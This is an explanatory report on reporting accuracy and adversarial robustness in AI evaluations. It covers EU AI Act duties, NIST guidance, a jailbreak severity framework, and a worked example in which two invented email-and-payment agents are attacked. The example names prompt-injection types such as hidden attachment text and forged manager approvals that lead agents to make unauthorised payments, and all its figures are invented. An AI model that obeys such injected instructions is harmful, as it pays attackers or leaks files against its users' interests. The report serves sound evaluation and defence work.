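Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no minimum score. Article 13 requires the provider to state in the instructions for use the levels it tested for and any foreseeable circumstances that could change them. A company that buys such a system should therefore learn both how well it ordinarily performs and how well it resists attack, but neither article requires the provider to publish the results.

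The Act uses "robustness" mainly to mean resistance to errors and faults, and treats inputs designed to fool a model as a cybersecurity issue. A high robustness figure in the instructions might therefore cover only resistance to noise and sensor failures.

The duties in both articles do not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use. The law firm VdA gives a date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in products.

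Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to evaluate general-purpose models classed as posing systemic risk, such as the most capable language models. This includes conducting and documenting adversarial tests. The article does not set the number of attack attempts to be tested or require providers to publish the results. The European Commission noted in its Omnibus proposal that the duties for general-purpose models already apply.

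Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55. Under the code, they send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and publish a summary if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary can leave out details that would weaken the safeguards if published. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) wrote a sample company policy based mainly on the code's safety and security chapter. The policy includes independent assessments, deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and a review at least once a year. METR warns that following the sample may not be enough to comply.

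US guidance is voluntary. In January 2026 NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides its advice into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft focuses on capabilities, but NIST writes in the introduction that many of the practices also apply to robustness. Princeton University researchers commented on the draft, calling accuracy "necessary but insufficient" as an objective and asking NIST to widen the scope.

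The AAIMES Network (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves a similar gap in its guidance. Its best-practice document for automated evaluations does not cover adversarial tests of safeguards. Government bodies do run such tests, but NIST (2026) lists its AI centre's agent-security evaluations, which measure robustness to new attacks, separately from its capability evaluations. Evaluators who want to report both results together have to combine advice from several documents.

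Two of these documents are particularly useful. The STREAM standard (2025), written in consultation with 23 experts, has a three-page template for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), applies more widely. It recommends that evaluators report the purpose, method, exact configuration, uncertainty and conflicts of interest, and whether a test represents someone asking once or in hundreds of different ways.

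### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

An attack success rate counts every success equally, but some jailbreaks are far more dangerous than others. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a framework for rating individual jailbreaks, but only those that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the framework's four scores, each from zero to three.

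| | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | About as capable as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

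The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. The framework combines all four into a rating from low to critical, and the capability gain sets the minimum and maximum rating. Developers still need the separate scores, because a powerful jailbreak that only experts can use may need a different response than a weaker one that anyone can look up.

The rating also depends on what else is available. If one company releases a model with weak safeguards, the capability-gain rating for a jailbreak of another company's model may drop to zero, even though that model is as easy to jailbreak as before. This is reasonable for deciding which weakness to fix first, since an attacker would gain little from the jailbreak. But a developer could not use the ratings alone to show that its safeguards had improved.

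The framework rates jailbreaks that someone has found, so it does not show how hard it is to find one or how many exist. A report should therefore give ratings alongside attack success rates. The ratings are provisional for now, since the Forum advises against relying on version 1.0 yet and is taking comments until 21 December 2026. Business Standard reports that the Forum also plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks. Anthropic published an early draft of its own severity framework in July, which Tom's Hardware considers strikingly similar to the Forum's.

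### A report on two invented systems

Heron and Wren are invented AI agents, and all the figures for them are invented too. A company wants an agent to read emails from suppliers, answer them and pay invoices. A laboratory tests both agents and begins its report with this information:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which agent the company should use for suppliers' emails and invoices |
| Threat model | An outsider wants a payment or a confidential file. They can email the company and practise on their own copy of the product, but cannot see inside it. They get up to 50 attempts per goal. |
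| Configuration | Heron 3.1 and Wren 2.4, through their APIs, with default filters on, the same instructions and tools, and a temperature of 1.0. Each can pay up to $1,000 without human approval. |
| Ordinary and attacked tasks | 400 tasks, each run once without an attack and once with each of four attack types |
| Adaptive test | 100 of the same tasks, with one attack goal each. Testers prepared for 20 hours per agent and could change the attack after every attempt. |
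| Judge | A language model, which people checked on 350 attacks per agent |
| Testers | An outside laboratory, paid by the buyer |
| Test dates | 2–13 November 2026 |

The results follow, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Result | Heron | Wren |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without attack | 92% (89–94%) | 86% (82–89%) |
| Tasks completed without harm, under the agent's worst attack type | 65% (60–70%) | 80% (76–84%) |
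| Attack success, plain instruction in an email | 1% (0–3%) | 7% (5–10%) |
| Attack success, hidden text in an attachment | 1% (0–3%) | 6% (4–9%) |
| Attack success, instruction in a long email thread | 2% (1–4%) | **8% (6–11%)** |
| Attack success, forged approval from a manager | **28% (24–33%)** | 7% (5–10%) |
| Average of the four attack types | 8% (6–11%) | 7% (5–10%) |
| At least one of the four types succeeds | 30% (26–35%) | 19% (15–23%) |
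| Adaptive attack, success within 1 attempt | 30% (22–40%) | 9% (5–16%) |
| Adaptive attack, success within 10 attempts | 58% (48–67%) | 22% (15–31%) |
| Adaptive attack, success within 50 attempts | 76% (67–83%) | 35% (26–45%) |
| Average attack cost per goal reached | $48 | $210 |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking emails refused | 3% (2–6%) | 9% (6–13%) |
| Successful attacks that the judge missed | 6% (2–16%) | 4% (1–13%) |
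| Failed attacks that the judge counted as successes | 1% (0–3%) | 3% (2–6%) |

The worst attack type for each agent is in bold. Heron is more accurate on ordinary tasks, but it is much easier to exploit.

### What each line helps to decide

The company can check the threat model to see whether the test covers the attackers it worries about. This threat model leaves out dishonest employees, who might be able to change the agent's instructions. If they are a serious concern, the company needs another test before it chooses either agent.

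The configuration lets a company check whether the results apply to the product it will use. If the company switches off the default filters or adds another tool, it should repeat at least the attack tests. Settings can also affect ordinary results. According to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), the draft of NIST AI 800-2 stresses documenting settings such as temperature and reasoning effort, and evaluation protocols may cap how much text an agent can process. Without a cap, one agent could do better only because it used more computing power.

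If the company expected no attacks, it would choose Heron for its ordinary performance. ISED warns that two scores with overlapping confidence intervals may not reflect a real difference. Here the intervals meet at 89%, but the six-point difference has its own interval of roughly two to ten points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A report that compares two systems should also give the interval for the difference.

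Performance under attack helps the company decide how many staff to keep in reserve. Heron's completion rate falls by 27 percentage points under its worst attack, and Wren's falls by six. The laboratory ran the same tasks with and without attacks, so harder tasks can't explain either fall.

The results by attack type show what to fix. On average, the agents are about equally safe, but more than a quarter of forged approvals work on Heron. The company could require managers to approve payments in a separate system that ignores emails. If that stopped every forged approval, the most effective remaining attack type would succeed against Heron only 2% of the time, and Heron might become the better choice. The laboratory would have to test this change with new adaptive attacks, because attackers would look for a way around it. Wren's failures are harder to fix because they are spread across all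 four attack types.

The company can use the results for each attempt budget to decide when to block a sender. If it could limit every attacker to ten attempts instead of 50, the success rate would fall from 76% to 58% for Heron and from 35% to 22% for Wren. An attacker who can open new email accounts would get more than ten attempts, so the company should not rely on this limit alone.

The cost figures help a company set a limit on the payments an agent can make. The laboratory estimated that each attempt costs $2 in fees and time, and it stopped attacking a goal once it succeeded. It made 1,824 attempts on Heron and reached 76 goals, so each success cost $3,648 / 76 = $48. It made 3,675 attempts on Wren and reached 35 goals, at $210 each. An attacker could profit from either agent if the limit were $1,000 per payment. With a $100 limit, an average success against Wren would cost more than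 the largest payment, but one against Heron would still be profitable. These figures exclude the testers' preparation, and a payment limit would not deter someone who wanted confidential files.

The over-refusal rate shows how much extra work the staff would have. The laboratory measured it on 300 harmless emails that look like attacks, such as a genuine reminder about an overdue invoice. For every 1,000 such emails, staff would have to handle about 30 that Heron refused or 90 that Wren refused. The rate for all harmless emails is probably lower, because most don't look suspicious.

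Corrected for judge error with the formula given earlier, the worst attack type's success rate is about 29% against Heron and about 5% against Wren, so the true gap is probably slightly wider than the measured one. Heron's two 1% results could consist entirely of false alarms. If the company has to choose between agents with rates this low, it should have people check more of the answers.

Several models can judge together, but people still need to check their judgments because the models may all make the same mistake. CAISI's tool for reviewing records of AI tests uses three models, each of which gives a confidence score from one to ten. In one set of results, CAISI counted only detections with an average score of at least five. A report should state this cut-off because it affects both kinds of judge error.

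The confidence intervals help the company decide whether to pay for more tests. The laboratory ran 1,600 fixed attacks on each agent, but the four attacks on one task may tend to succeed or fail together, so it calculated the intervals for the averages as if it had run only 400 attacks. For the same reason, adding new tasks gives more information than running more attacks on the same ones. In its statistical guidance, NIST AI 800-3, CAISI proposes a more precise method, the generalised linear mixed model, which can estimate both how much tasks vary in difficulty and how well each system performs.

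The test dates help the company decide when to test again. It should retest whenever the agent's maker changes the model or its filters, and after a set period in case attackers have found new methods.

Readers also need to know who paid for the test and what other interests the testers have. Gray Swan says it keeps full editorial control over its public evaluations and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. But it developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks in its tracker with Nvidia, whose models it also ranks. Readers should know about this partnership even though the prompt injection results show no sign of favouritism, with an Nvidia model in last place.

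### Objections to reporting both

ISED says that a full public account of a jailbreak test would amount to an attack manual, and recommends giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as government institutes, and to the system's developer. For Heron, the public report could include the success rates, attempt budgets and costs, while only the maker and trusted bodies would receive the wording of the attacks. Even the label "forged approval" gives attackers a clue, so the laboratory could wait to name the weakness until the maker has fixed it.

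Withholding the success rates as well would leave customers unable to protect themselves, and private reporting doesn't guarantee a fix. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave says that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks. He leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers. He says the developers listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own deadlines and don't promise to act. FAR.AI sells no rival model, but it has an interest in developers taking its findings seriously.

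Another objection is that developers will train their systems on the published tests. ISED recommends keeping a large share of the prompts secret, because developers can use the public ones to generate similar training examples. Comparing results on public and secret prompts can also reveal such training. If attacks succeeded against a new version of Heron on 2% of public prompts and 15% of equally difficult secret ones, the public result would make Heron look more robust than it is.

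NIST has begun to offer tests on secret data. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that the first tasks are in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme does not yet measure resistance to attack. MLCommons (2026) plans to periodically revise the list of attack types in its jailbreak benchmark. It also plans to write the attacks as code so that others can check and reproduce them, and so verify the results. But anyone with the code could also train a model on the attacks, so MLCommons would need to control who receives it. Adaptive tests are less vulnerable to this because testers can write new attacks.

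Adaptive tests cost more, however. The one for Heron and Wren cost about $11,000 and also took 40 hours to prepare. The money is about what a company would lose to 11 fraudulent payments of $1,000, so the test may be worthwhile for a company that processes many invoices, but not for a small shop.

A company can reduce the cost by starting with known attacks. FAR.AI has published a minimal standard that lists attacks a leading model should withstand. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* explains that meeting the standard does not make a model secure, but a model that fails it is open to publicly documented techniques that other developers already block. The company can reject systems that fail and pay for adaptive tests only on the rest, starting with the attacker goals that would do the most harm. If it skips the adaptive test, it should write "not tested" in that row of the report,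 because readers might take a missing row to mean nothing went wrong.

Some developers reasonably object that robustness is a property of the whole product rather than the model, since customers use the model together with filters, permission limits and monitoring. A Frontier Model Forum (2025) report on safeguards covers protections inside the model and around it, along with their known limitations. Business Standard reports that in one of Anthropic's tests with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, filters called Constitutional Classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

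A customer whose product includes those filters should look mainly at the 4.4%, while one who plans to run the model without them needs the 86%. The difference also shows how much the product depends on its filters, which matters if an attacker finds a way around them. Testers should therefore report both results where they can. If they can test only the finished product, they should say so and not credit the model with the product's robustness.

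Testing the whole product is also the only way to find weaknesses that come from its connections. According to Business Standard, Microsoft thinks an incident's severity should depend on its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, not on the jailbreak technique. The same forged approval could cause a wrong answer in a chatbot but a $1,000 loss in Heron.

Worst-case results can also exaggerate the risk when attacks are rare. Heron would then be the better choice for many companies, and a report with only attack results might lead them to reject it. Companies can check whether Heron is better for them by estimating what each agent's failures would cost. The table assumes that an unfinished task costs $5 of staff time, a successful attack costs $1,000, and every attacker makes one attempt with the agent's worst attack type.

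| Share of tasks under attack | Cost of Heron's failures per 1,000 tasks | Cost of Wren's failures per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | $400 | $700 |
| 0.05% | $540 | $740 |
| 0.15% | $820 | $820 |
| 1% | $3,200 | $1,500 |

Heron costs less as long as fewer than 0.15% of tasks are attacked. For a company with 2,000 tasks a month, that threshold is three tasks. If a successful attack cost only $100, the threshold would be about 1.5%, or 30 tasks a month.

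The objection is therefore a reason to add ordinary performance and an estimate of how often attacks occur to the report, while keeping the worst case. The company also has to consider that attacks may become more common once criminals learn that forged approvals work on Heron.

### When to combine the results into one score

A single score is easier to use, especially for a buyer comparing 20 products, but the ranking can depend on how the evaluator calculates it. Suppose the evaluator averages the share of ordinary tasks completed with the share of attacks resisted. If the second figure is the average over the four attack types, Heron scores (92 + 92) / 2 = 92 and Wren scores (86 + 93) / 2 = 89.5. If it is the figure for the attack type each agent resisted least, Heron scores (92 + 72) / 2 = 82 and Wren scores (86 + 92) / 2 = 89. A buyer who saw only one of these scores for each agent would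 not know that the other method reverses the ranking.

The average also gives one percentage point of ordinary performance the same weight as one point of resistance to attack. For the company in the cost example, a successful attack does 200 times as much damage as an unfinished task, so equal weights make no sense.

A combined score is defensible when it is used for one decision by people who face the same costs. The company could rank 20 agents by expected cost, because it can estimate what an unfinished task and a fraudulent payment would cost it. The t-DCF in voice recognition works this way. The company should repeat the calculation with several attack rates and check whether the same agent still ranks first. A developer can similarly use the Forum's combined rating to decide which jailbreak to fix first, because it is comparing weaknesses in its own products.

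A public report needs separate figures for average accuracy and adversarial robustness because its readers face different attackers and different consequences from errors. The evaluator can add a combined score for convenience, as long as the report also gives the formula, the weights and the separate figures so that readers can calculate their own.

Separate figures are also necessary when some failures are unacceptable however well a system performs on ordinary questions. A combined score that gives enough weight to convenience could rank a chatbot that helps people make biological weapons above a safer one because it answers ordinary questions slightly better. A buyer or regulator can avoid this by setting a limit on attack success within a stated number of attempts, then comparing ordinary performance only among the systems that meet it. If the company in the example set the limit at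 40% within 50 adaptive attempts, it would reject Heron, which has a rate of 76%. Wren's measured rate of 35% meets the limit, but its confidence interval extends to 45%, so the company should test more goals before relying on that result.
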